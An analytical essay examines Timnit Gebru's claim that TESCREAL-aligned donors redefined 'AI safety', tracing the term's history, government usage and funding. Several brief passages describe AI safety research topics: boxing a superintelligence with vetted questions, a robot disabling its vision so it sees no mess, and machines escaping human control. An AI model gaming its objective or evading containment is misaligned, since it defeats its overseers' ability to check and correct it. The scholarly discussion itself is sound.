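# Timnit Gebru's Claim That "AI Safety" Was Captured by the TESCREAL Movement

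## What Gebru claimed

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist and a critic of large technology companies who used to work for one. Since November 2022 she has argued that rich backers of a cluster of futurist movements turned "AI safety" into a project about superintelligent machines and human extinction, to the detriment of people whom AI already harms. The meaning of "AI safety" is disputed. Engineers use it to mean making a system do its job without hurting anyone. Many researchers use it to mean preventing catastrophes, including extinction, and others want it to cover every harm that AI does, from false arrests to underpaid labour. Much of the dispute over Gebru's claim is about which of these uses came first, which became dominant, and why.

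Gebru was born in Ethiopia to Eritrean parents, according to an Associated Press interview in Fortune (2022). She became known for her work in AI ethics, the study of harms that AI does to people and groups. With Joy Buolamwini she wrote *Gender Shades* (2018), which found racial and gender bias in facial recognition software. She then co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020. According to The Stanford Daily's *Utopia for Whom?* (2023), Google fired her that month for refusing to withdraw an unpublished paper on the dangers of large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots. A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies AI from the standpoint of the people and places most likely to suffer from it.

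### The seven movements

Gebru developed the argument with Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian who had spent years inside one of the movements in question. The two were writing a paper on the ideas behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical or planned system able to do most intellectual tasks, and they kept having to stop and list the affiliations of each person they mentioned. Torres coped with this by proposing an acronym, TESCREAL, and went through its letters at a public event in July 2023, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*:

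- Transhumanism: the belief that people should use technology to enhance the human body and mind radically.
- Extropianism: the first organised transhumanist movement, which formed in the early 1990s around Max More's Extropy Institute.
- Singularitarianism: a version of transhumanism that looks forward to the "singularity", usually the moment when an AI begins to improve itself and soon leaves human intelligence far behind.
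- Cosmism, in its modern form: the hope of colonising space and re-engineering the universe. Its best-known advocate is Ben Goertzel, whom Torres credits with naming AGI in 2007.
- Rationalism: a community that tries to reason better (not the older philosophical doctrine of that name).
- Effective altruism (EA): a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good.
- Longtermism: the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. The word dates from 2017.

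Torres illustrated the overlap with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, helped to found longtermism and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Gebru said that "they all go to the same conferences". Gebru and Torres also trace the ideologies to early twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. On Torres's account, some of these eugenicists went on to develop transhumanism, which would improve people through technology instead. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the finished paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) lists further common traits: talk of paradise and doom, a preoccupation with IQ, and influence among technology billionaires. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, doubts that the label is very informative.

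This work discusses eugenics far more than the word "safety", and Gebru has said that the eugenics angle drew her to the project. But the movement's origins do little to settle her claim about AI safety, because a movement might take over a field's vocabulary or leave it alone, whatever its past.

### From a "brand" of safety to a "co-opted" one

Gebru first set out the claim at length on 30 November 2022, a few weeks after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose owner, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of EA's largest funders. In Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022), she accused EA of creating "a race to proliferate harmful systems, ironically in the name of 'AI safety'". She argued that many effective altruists considered the chance of an AGI exterminating humanity the world's most pressing problem, and that billionaires who agreed,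 several of whom she named, paid for companies, institutes and campus courses devoted to it. "Research priorities follow the funding", she wrote. One of the companies was OpenAI, whose founders promised an AGI that would benefit everyone and which released a large language model, GPT-3, in 2020. According to Gebru, rivals then hurried to build bigger models, and the hateful text and disinformation that she and her co-authors had warned about followed.

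The essay also uses "safety" in its everyday product sense. OpenAI had restricted the sharing of photorealistic faces made with its image generator, then dropped the restriction after newer companies called such measures "paternalistic". Gebru counted that rule among the "few safety features" that companies were removing to compete. She clearly thought that the organisations talking most about safety were providing less of it.

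In the essay, Gebru wrote of a *brand* of AI safety that OpenAI had popularised, which implies that there were other versions. She did not state that "AI safety" had once belonged to somebody else.

Gebru then gave two talks in February 2023. At SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, she spent most of her time on EA and related movements, then explained why she thinks AGI is unsafe by nature. The Stanford Daily reported that on 15 February she told about 150 Stanford students and affiliates that trying to build AGI was "an inherently unsafe practice" and called for "well-scoped, well-defined systems" instead.

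In a tweet on 10 March, Gebru (2023) recommended a paper by Heidy Khlaaf as being about "actual safety rather than the co-opted 'AI safety' which is the opposite". Khlaaf had complained that machine-learning researchers were borrowing and misusing established terms from safety and security engineering, including "safety" and "red teaming". "Co-opted" is therefore Gebru's own word, and at least on that occasion she meant that the term had been taken from engineering. This is a narrower charge than the one people often hear, that extinction researchers took the term from AI ethics.

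The word "captured" does not appear in the Wired essay or the tweet, and Gebru did not use it in her long conversation with Torres at the Truthdig event. She may have used it elsewhere, but it is safest to treat "capture" as a name for her argument that a group with its own aims gains enough control over a field to decide what the field's name means and what the field works on.

At the Truthdig event, Gebru described the change from her own experience. Ten years earlier, she said, the people who worried about superintelligence were "fringe"; colleagues laughed at them, and a researcher could avoid them. By 2023 they were at the forefront of the funding and of the large new companies, and "they're actually preventing me from doing my job". She also complained that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, had called her concerns minuscule compared with his own when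 asked about them on CNN. These recollections come from an interested party. They are good evidence of how the shift felt from inside AI ethics, but not of how much work on present harms went undone.

Gebru and Torres published the full paper in April 2024 in *First Monday*, an online journal. Their most direct statement about the term "AI safety", which Jaiswal quotes, is that "framing the AGI agenda as a safety issue" lets companies describe themselves as AI safety organisations while they make unsafe products, centralise power and escape accountability. In the 2022 essay, Gebru had accused ideological donors of bending research towards their fears. In the paper, she and Torres added that companies also benefit from the label.

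### Why she thinks nobody can show that AGI is safe

Gebru's idea of what safety requires comes from engineering. To test a product, an engineer has to know what it is for, because its purpose determines who will use it and in what conditions, and therefore what counts as a failure. For example, a tester can measure how often a video captioning program gets words wrong, for which accents and with how much background noise, and approve it for captions if the errors are rare enough. That approval doesn't show that the program is safe for taking dictation in an operating theatre, which would need a separate test.

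AGI has no such purpose. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", without specifying who will use the system or for what. Testers therefore cannot list the failures to look for, and some uses will remain unexamined however many tests the system passes. In their abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres conclude that such undefined systems "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". On this view, more research could not find a way to make AGI safe, and they propose building systems with a stated task instead.

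Gebru raised a related problem on Ethan Zuckerman's podcast Reimagining the Internet, in an episode from about 2023. Companies do not disclose what text they train their models on, so when a model passes an exam, outsiders can't know whether the questions were in its training data. Disclosure would largely solve this problem, but it would not give a purpose to a model that lacks one. Gebru also passed on a story about a doctor who assumed that a chatbot's diagnoses must be accurate, even without anyone selling it as a diagnostic tool.

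The argument is good, but it doesn't establish that general models are "inherently unsafe", because being unable to show that something is safe is different from its being dangerous. A regulator could also examine a general model one use at a time, or test it for a particular danger, such as helping people make weapons. Gebru would presumably reply that a company selling one model for everything doesn't plan to limit it to the uses it has tested. People who fear extinction can accept all of this reasoning, and some of them say that if nobody can verify that an all-purpose machine is safe, that is a reason not to build one. On this point, Gebru disagrees with them mostly about which harms come first.

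### "Two sides of the same coin"

Gebru nevertheless puts the people who promise an AI paradise and the people who dread an AI apocalypse in one camp. Torres, who knows the reasoning from the inside, explained at the Truthdig event that the enthusiasts and the "doomers" want much the same future, in which digital people spread through space and live more or less for ever. They differ over how likely AGI is to kill everyone before that happens.

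Torres cited an estimate that 10<sup>58</sup> people could live in the accessible universe. By comparison, 1.3 billion people now live in multidimensional poverty. If every life counts equally and an action's value is the number of lives at stake multiplied by the change in probability, then raising the chance of that vast future by one part in 10<sup>40</sup> is worth 10<sup>18</sup> lives, several hundred million times the number of people in poverty. On this reasoning, AGI is what matters, whether one expects it to secure those future lives or forfeit them. Torres objected that present harms always rank last next to numbers like these, not that longtermists think such harms unimportant in themselves. For Gebru, this explains longtermism's appeal to rich donors, because a factory owner who accepts it can set out to save humanity while regarding racial discrimination in his own factory as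 a small concern.

She also gave a history of the companies trying to build AGI. Billionaires including Elon Musk backed DeepMind, which set out to build it. When Google bought DeepMind, Musk and others became alarmed and founded OpenAI as a safer alternative. In her telling, some of OpenAI's people then left to found Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was not committed enough to effective altruism. In 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and, as Gebru told it, announced his own AI company, xAI, "the next day". (The letter came out in March and Musk announced xAI in July.) In her account, each warning about AGI was followed by another company trying to build it. *Whose Safety?*, a November 2026 paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, makes a similar argument, holding that the threat of apocalypse "animates their quest to develop it first".

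This is persuasive as an account of the companies' founders. It fits less well for people who want nobody to build AGI and have no company to promote, but Gebru tends to treat the two groups as one.

### What others have added

Other writers have stated the claim more strongly than Gebru did. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), which tries to map the dispute between AI ethics and alignment (research on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), reports that some critics trace *all* alignment concerns to eugenics. Gebru and Torres are more careful, and Jaiswal notes that they concede not everyone who works towards AGI holds TESCREAL views. *Whose Safety?* credits them with an argument about the roots of "the AI safety movement", although the stated target of their abstract is the push to build AGI. Jaiswal discusses safety under the heading "Co-opting safety", but the sentence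 quoted there from Gebru and Torres's paper does not use the verb "co-opt". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum had also read "co-opted" into the Wired essay, months before Gebru used the word in a tweet.

### Four claims in one

Put together, Gebru's statements make a story with four parts, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

1. "AI safety" had an earlier meaning, closer to engineering safety or to protection from harm in general.
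2. The extinction meaning replaced it.
3. Money from people aligned with the TESCREAL movements caused the change.
4. People whom AI harms today lost attention or resources as a result.

Gebru has not argued equally for all four claims. In the tweet, she asserts the earlier meaning of "AI safety" in half a sentence and assumes that it was replaced. She gives the most support to the claim about money, in the Wired essay, but she showed only that the money and the change of direction arrived together. She cares most about the loss to people harmed today, but that claim is the vaguest of the four. It could mean that work on present harms shrank, or only that it became a smaller share of a growing total.

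Some parts of the claim could also be true while others are false. Donors might have funded a new field without taking its name from anyone, which would be influence but not a takeover. Or the word "safety" might have changed its meaning while research on discrimination and surveillance kept growing.

In 2026 Gebru has returned to the subject in interviews with *Democracy Now!* in August and October and with *Wired* in September, and in her book *Deep Unlearning*. She now puts more weight on company marketing and on regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to bind it. She had already raised both themes on *Reimagining the Internet*, where she argued that talk of extinction was "extremely useful" to corporations because legislators who worry about a rogue machine do not ask about stolen data or underpaid workers, and because a product seems more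 worth buying if it might be powerful enough to end the world. Her argument about sales depends on companies exaggerating what their models can do, and models have become far more capable since she made it. Her argument about legislators holds however capable the models are. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the institute's page on the 2024 paper, makes the same charge, describing the use of the language of "safety" to "evade accountability".

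The newer emphasis leaves three of the four parts unchanged and makes the one about money less specific. Donors who sincerely fear extinction and companies that profit from other people's fear are different causes, and the evidence for them differs too. Donors make grants, while companies lobby and advertise. The more the explanation relies on commercial interest, the less it needs TESCREAL, because a company could use the word "safety" the way Gebru describes even if no one on its board had heard of the TESCREAL ideologies.

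## What "AI safety" meant before and after 2022

If the term "AI safety" was "co-opted", it must have belonged to another group first. The two candidates are safety engineers, to whom Gebru's tweet refers, and AI ethics researchers, whom people who repeat her claim often have in mind.

The dated texts show that engineers worked on making AI safe well before there was a field called "AI safety". But the phrase seems to come mostly from people worried about superintelligence, who were using it by the early 2010s. Researchers who studied discrimination mostly used other words until about 2020.

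### Safe robots and safe medicine

*The First Law of Robotics* (1994), by the University of Washington computer scientists Weld and Etzioni, warned that society would reject autonomous agents "unless we have some credible means of making them safe". The title comes from Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being, but the paper's examples are more mundane than Asimov's. In one, a construction robot fills a pothole as ordered but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In another, a program told to free up disk space deletes files that nobody has backed up.

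Weld and Etzioni proposed giving an agent a list of conditions it must never disturb. Before adding an action to its plan, the agent checks the action's effects against every condition. If deleting a file would break a rule about backups, the agent can copy the file to tape first. If it finds no workaround, it must leave the action out, even if that means refusing an order. They called an agent "safe" if it is guaranteed to respect the list. The list could include a rule against discrimination if someone could write it as a logical formula, but Weld and Etzioni wrote about road hazards, guns and computer files.

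John Fox, a British researcher, came to the subject through medicine. In the early 1990s he set up a project to design AI systems that doctors could trust with clinical decisions, and he and Subrata Das later published *Safe and Sound* (2000), a book about AI in "hazardous applications". In an interview with MIRI, *John Fox on AI safety*, he said he had naively assumed that AI developers would accept the same "duty of care" as drug companies, which must show that a product is safe before they sell it. His complaint about commercial developers resembles Gebru's: he said they concentrated on getting and keeping customers, and "safety always takes a back seat".

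The engineering meaning therefore existed before worries about chatbots. But neither Fox nor Weld and Etzioni seem to have used "AI safety" as the name of a field. When Fox (2001) told colleagues about the book in *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems*, he used the longer phrase. In the interview, the phrase "AI safety issues" comes from the questioner, who was working for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to keep a superintelligent machine from destroying humanity.

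### From "Friendly AI" to "AI safety"

MIRI had once preferred the term "Friendly AI". Under its earlier name, the Singularity Institute, it published *Creating Friendly AI*, about how to build a machine that would act well towards people. Blake, Stahl and Fairweather, in *Robot Ethics*, found the institute's analysis insufficient and proposed a different route to "ethical intelligent artificial agents". In that debate, "ethics" referred to making machines behave morally, which has little to do with what Gebru means by AI ethics.

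Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wanted to replace that debate with engineering. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013), a chapter that grew out of a 2011 conference, he argued that letting machines make ethical decisions was a mistake. He proposed instead "a new science of safety engineering", which would produce systems that could prove they were safe even while redesigning themselves to be more intelligent.

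Yampolskiy developed the idea with Joshua Fox, an associate of the Singularity Institute. *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2013) announced "a new field which we will term 'AI Safety Engineering'" and described how to keep a superintelligence in sealed hardware as a common theme in "AI safety research". It suggested that trained "AI safety engineers" should vet any question people put to such a machine. For example, a scientist who has devised two possible cures for cancer, each needing three years of tests, might ask which to try first. Because the scientist designed both cures, the machine can't hide a trick in its answer, and bad advice wastes three years at most. The paper uses "safety" to mean protecting humanity as a whole from a machine that doesn't exist yet.

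This is the closest the record comes to the takeover that Gebru's tweet alleges. Yampolskiy and Fox borrowed the name of an established profession for a problem on which much of its usual practice, such as learning from past accidents, is of little use. But they did so openly, said that the field was new, and cited Weld and Etzioni among their predecessors. This was about ten years before Gebru's Wired essay, when by her own account people with such worries were on the fringe.

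Later accounts mostly agree about where the field came from. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) traces it to concerns about AGI that became prominent in the mid-2000s, and *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) starts with Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known thinker. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) go further and write that the catastrophic meaning is as old as "the phrase 'AI safety' itself". Their evidence is a statement of MIRI's aims, which shows how MIRI thought but doesn't rule out earlier use of the phrase by an engineer. Even so, showing that the phrase once had a settled engineering meaning would require texts in which it did.

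Not everyone worried about the far future had adopted the term "AI safety", either. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter that thousands of people signed. Its title referred to "robust and beneficial" AI and did not mention safety.

### "Concrete Problems" and its critics

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, brought the term "AI safety" into mainstream machine learning and moved it closer to engineering. The paper is about accidents, which it defines as "unintended and harmful behavior" arising from poor design. It illustrates these with an office cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route, switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess, or push a wet mop into an electrical socket.

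In mid-2016, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" noted that public discussions often called the prevention of AI accidents "AI safety", and that much of the discussion had been about extreme scenarios such as superintelligence. The paper argued that accidents could be studied without those scenarios, and that dwelling on them could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions". It aimed to bring the subject back to ordinary systems. If the extinction meaning replaced an engineering one after 2022, the engineering one had been dominant for only a few years.

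A critic could reply that the paper by Amodei and colleagues made the extinction agenda respectable by giving it problems to study in the laboratory. *Mind the Gap!* supports that reading, since it describes the paper as putting Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's concerns into practice. Amodei and colleagues hoped their work would help with both immediate and long-term risks, so I see no need to choose between the two readings.

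The paper is less clear about discrimination. In the introduction, Amodei and colleagues "strongly support" work on privacy, security and fairness, but call accidents "another class of problem". Near the end they list the same topics, including making sure systems "don't discriminate", under the heading "Related Problems in Safety". The heading could mean that fairness is a safety problem or only that it is related to such problems. Either way, they left it to other people. Their definition of an accident also excludes much of what worries Gebru, because the outcome has to surprise the designer. For example, if a police force buys a face recognition system to track protesters and it works perfectly, the result is not an accident under this definition.

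Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, objected to that limit. They posted the paper around the start of 2024, but it cites nothing later than 2020 and they probably wrote it then, while both were at the AI Now Institute. They took three of the five problems in the original paper and looked for a real case of each. One was the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software had failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check on operators afterwards but rarely did, and the official investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture", which a better algorithm would not have fixed.

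Raji and Dobbe then extended the idea of a side effect to harms that occur before anyone switches a system on. These included harms to the badly paid workers who label disturbing images, to the millions of people whose faces go into training data, and to the climate from computing. They wanted a definition of safety that was "cognizant of power structures" and gave affected communities a say.

This paper is the clearest early attempt in these texts to bring the protection of marginalised people under the name "AI safety". It also counts against the idea that the name had always covered such work, because Raji and Dobbe asked for an "expanded" framing and described the accident-based meaning as the current one. Raji knew the AI ethics literature well and had written a paper with Gebru.

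### The separate vocabulary of AI ethics

By then, people who studied discrimination by machines had their own vocabulary. In 2018, their workshops on "fairness, accountability and transparency" in machine learning grew into the conference now known as FAccT, whose first proceedings included Gebru and Buolamwini's *Gender Shades*. A second conference, on AI, ethics and society (AIES), began the same year. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formal beginnings of AI safety and AI ethics to the mid-2010s, with safety researchers starting from alignment and ethics researchers from principles such as fairness and privacy. On that account, the two fields developed in parallel, each under its own name.

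The titles of Gebru's papers from before 2022 follow the same pattern. They mention "accuracy disparities" (*Gender Shades*), the "ethical concerns" of auditing facial recognition (a 2020 paper with Raji and others), and the "dangers" of language models (the paper over which she lost her job at Google). Titles are weak evidence, since a writer can care about safety without mentioning it in a title. Her proposal that every dataset should come with a datasheet, as electronic components do, shows that she was already borrowing from engineers. But none of this suggests that she or her colleagues regarded "AI safety" as the name of their field.

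The two candidate meanings started to merge shortly before her Wired essay. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) drew seven lessons for AI from system safety, a branch of engineering that has studied accidents in software-controlled machinery for decades, and applied them to public organisations as well as to infrastructure. System safety engineers look at managers, rules and users along with the machine, so a welfare office that wrongly cuts off claimants can count as a safety failure. If Gebru's "actual safety" has a tradition behind it, this is the best candidate, but it was not what most people in machine learning meant by "AI safety".

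### What governments meant by it

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, governments took up the term, and at first they used it broadly. The British government held an AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and launched an AI Safety Institute there. The institute's original remit ran from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. The summit, however, concentrated on "frontier" models, the most capable ones. The institute's American counterpart said in 2024, in a document that Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote, that it existed to advance "the understanding and mitigation of risks of advanced AI", a description that doesn't specify which harms it would study.

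The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was also broad at first. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* cites the 2025 edition as an example of "AI safety" used as an umbrella term, because it covers deliberate misuse such as cyberattacks and disinformation. That edition also discussed bias and privacy. Some critics thought a longer list of risks was not enough. Dobbe (2025) titled his response to the report *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*.

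British usage then narrowed abruptly. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its work on "serious AI risks with security implications", and mentioned chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025). eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure from the institute's broad 2023 remit. But Kyle said the work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been security from the start. If Hogarth is right, the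 2023 remit never described the institute's real priorities.

With the renaming, the government dropped bias from its concerns but kept the danger of machines escaping human control. Ten days later, in a statement to Parliament, it cited Bengio's report and warned of risks "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

The United States also dropped "safety" in June 2025, when the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a favourite term of the futurists. Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that developers usually reserve the term for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The agency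 that houses the centre now has a page headed *Super intelligence* about its ordinary work on AI standards.

Companies have narrowed the term in a similar way. The larger AI developers publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities that would oblige them to add safeguards. *Whose Safety?* finds that these frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most do not include discrimination among the triggers for safeguards. The two exceptions are Cohere's framework and Nvidia's, which covers "unlawful discrimination at scale".

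This gives some support to the second part of Gebru's claim. The official British meaning of "AI safety" included discrimination in 2023 and stopped including it in 2025. But extinction did not simply replace it. Most of the dangers on Kyle's list are crimes and attacks by people, and a minister can worry about those without any interest in the far future. Kyle also presented the change as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy", which someone who expected AI to end the world would be unlikely to do.

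### What the term should cover

Several scholars have tried to widen the meaning again. Lazar and Nelson called the field's technical agenda "inadequate" in *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023). They argued that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the dangers of advanced AI. They also noted that large companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting their "trust and safety" teams, which dealt with harms from existing systems.

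That detail helps Gebru more than most of the early texts do. "Trust and safety" is the technology industry's established name for work against online abuse and harassment, so "safety" already had a use that meant protecting people from present harm. But that use applied to online platforms in general, and Lazar and Nelson themselves called AI safety a "young research program". They wanted a say in what the field would become, which doesn't imply that anyone had captured it.

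In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers. They found these by searching two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work up to 1 November 2023, the day the British summit opened, and following the citations of 11 influential papers. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, which can, for example, make an image classifier fail when a picture is slightly corrupted. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour by AI agents and included the few papers on existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is a continuation of ordinary technological safety, and that recent debate had narrowed it to the risk of extinction and perhaps overshadowed decades of engineering.

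This supports Gebru's view that public discussion had narrowed, but suggests that extinction had not taken over the research. However, the result depends heavily on the search. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh looked for papers on AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", so they would catch many papers on robustness whether or not the researchers saw their work as AI safety. They also left out online forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. And because they did not search for "fairness" or "bias", the review can't show whether discrimination ever counted as a safety problem. The review is good evidence that there was plenty of engineering work, but weaker evidence about who controlled the term "AI safety".

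Some engineers already use the wider meaning. *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026), a review of 333 sources for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British engineering safety charity, calls the concept of safety in AI "disputed and evolving". It counts harm to workers and the environment throughout the supply chain as safety problems. For instance, a camera system may protect workers in a dangerous factory only because exploited workers elsewhere labelled its training images. Gebru could therefore accept this engineering approach to safety and still include the people she wants to protect.

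Harding and Kirk-Giannini make the most systematic case for a broad definition. They distinguish three conceptions of AI safety. The Safety Conception includes all research that aims to prevent or reduce any kind of harm from AI. The Catastrophic Conception includes only research on disasters from future systems, and the Engineering Conception only work that uses the methods of safety engineering. They ask which conception would be best to adopt, judging each by how well it explains what existing safety research has in common and how much it would help reduce harm.

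Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the Catastrophic Conception does badly on the first test because most technical safety research consists of experiments on current models and applies to small harms as well as large ones. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the text it learned from. The Engineering Conception has the opposite fault because it excludes theoretical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power. On the second test, either restriction would lower the priority of some useful research before anyone had weighed its merits. A narrow definition would also let companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation, which is close to Gebru's complaint. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that research on both kinds of harm should appear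 at the same conferences.

One worry is that preventing catastrophes would then get less attention. They answer that this work would keep its priority if it does the most to reduce harm, though they suspect it doesn't. Their second test is easier to pass than it looks, because they imagine a community that both adopts the broad definition and ranks every project on its merits. A real community could adopt the definition and still let its largest donors choose the projects.

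Their argument supports what Gebru wants but undercuts her account of the term's history. They agree that bias and surveillance belong within AI safety and that many in the field have wrongly treated them as marginal, but they regard the catastrophic meaning as the original one. Their definition also leaves out some of what she cares about. They count the concentration of power in private hands as a harm, but say that questions of power and legitimacy often don't fit the language of harm reduction. One such question is whether a few companies have any right to decide that the world should have AGI. For Gebru, that question comes before any question about how to make AGI safe.

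## Who paid for AI safety, and whether that amounts to capture

A handful of rich donors paid for much of the early work called "AI safety". Gebru's essay in Wired listed their spending, and most of the list is accurate. But the largest sums on it were investments in companies or pledges that the backers never fully paid. Donations to safety research were far smaller.

### Checking the list

The essay named seven donors. Jaan Tallinn (a co-founder of Skype), Dustin Moskovitz (a co-founder of Facebook) and Sam Bankman-Fried had spent heavily on preventing an AI catastrophe. According to Torres's Truthdig essay, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Vitalik Buterin, who invented the cryptocurrency Ethereum, was the main funder of the Future of Life Institute. The link to AI safety is weaker for Elon Musk and Peter Thiel. Gebru noted that each had spoken at an EA conference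 and that Musk had called longtermism a "close match for my philosophy". That suggests sympathy, but it doesn't show that they wanted the same things as Tallinn or Moskovitz.

The essay also said that Silicon Valley figures including Musk and Thiel had committed $1 billion to OpenAI. OpenAI's launch announcement in December 2015 gives that figure but also lists other backers, including Amazon Web Services and the Indian company Infosys. In 2024, during a dispute with Musk, OpenAI said it had received less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. These included Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), a grant-maker funded mainly by Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its $30 million grant in 2017 came with a seat on OpenAI's board. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, and OpenAI used Microsoft's computers to train GPT-3, the model that Gebru blames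 for starting the race. The donors helped to found OpenAI, but they didn't supply most of what it needed to build GPT-3.

Gebru was right that most of Anthropic's first $704 million came from rich supporters of EA. She dated all of it to 2021, but the company raised most of the money in 2022. The table lists those two rounds with some later ones.

| Date | Amount | Lead or main investor |
|---|---|---|
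| May 2021 | $124 million | Jaan Tallinn |
| April 2022 | $580 million | Sam Bankman-Fried |
| May 2023 | $450 million | Spark Capital |
| September 2023 to November 2024 | $8 billion | Amazon |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | ICONIQ |
| November 2026 | about $81 billion | Public share sale |

Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million in Anthropic, or 71 per cent of its first two rounds. Gebru said at the Truthdig event in July 2023 that most of Anthropic's money had come from him, but the May round had already cut his share of the funding to about 43 per cent, even without counting a separate investment by Google. She also spoke of him giving the money, when he had bought shares, which the administrators of the bankrupt FTX sold in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. A shareholder profits when an AI company sells more AI, even if he invested for the sake of safety. Gebru can fairly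 say that such money helped fund the AI race, but it doesn't count as funding for safety research.

The smaller items on her list show how donors reached universities. The FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's charity, sponsored an AI safety workshop with $100,000 in prizes at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Gebru called these "best paper awards" and said she had never seen such a sum in any academic discipline. According to the workshop's website, half of the money was for the best papers and half was for analyses of how a paper's subject related to wider problems with AI. The website later listed Open Philanthropy as the sponsor.

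Gebru gave no total for the "community building grants" that EA organisations paid to recruit students. Shazeda Ahmed, a UCLA researcher who has studied the safety community, described similar spending in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024). She said that the Future Fund paid for some computer science professors to skip a term's teaching, and that they regarded this as an ordinary grant and didn't ask what beliefs lay behind it. In the same discussion, Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society said that EA and longtermist non-profits spent $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress.

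### Donations beside company and government money

Annual donations for AI safety seem to have grown from a few million dollars in the mid-2010s to somewhat over $100 million in the mid-2020s. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute distributed about $7 million, mostly from Musk. Stephen McAleese estimated in a 2023 overview of the field's funding that Open Philanthropy had by then spent about $336 million on AI safety, roughly 12 per cent of all its grants. The Future Fund reported $132 million in grants and investments in its first four months, in 2022, but these also covered pandemics and other causes. Longterm Wiki's *Field Building and Community* gives a philanthropic total of $110–130 million for 2024. It cites McAleese's overview for this figure, but the overview first appeared before 2024, so the figure is only a rough guide.

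These sums were large for such a small field. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a set of interviews with people who signed that year's pause letter, cites an estimate that only 80 to 120 researchers in the world worked full-time on alignment. Longterm Wiki counts 1,100 people in AI safety by 2025, just over half of them in technical jobs.

Governments began funding AI safety later than the donors did. In 2023 Britain committed £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, about as much as all the donors gave in a year. The American institute began with about $10 million. AI companies don't publish comparable safety budgets, and their promises are not a reliable guide to what they spend. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new alignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured, but it disbanded the team less than a year later.

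Donations to AI safety are much smaller than investments in building AI. Amazon's $8 billion investment in Anthropic would cover more than sixty years of safety philanthropy at the 2024 rate. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, billionaires including Sam Altman and Marc Andreessen have contributed "tens of billions of dollars to the TESCREAL bundle". Safety donations are too small to account for that total, so it must include money for building AI or for other projects. It therefore doesn't show who paid for safety.

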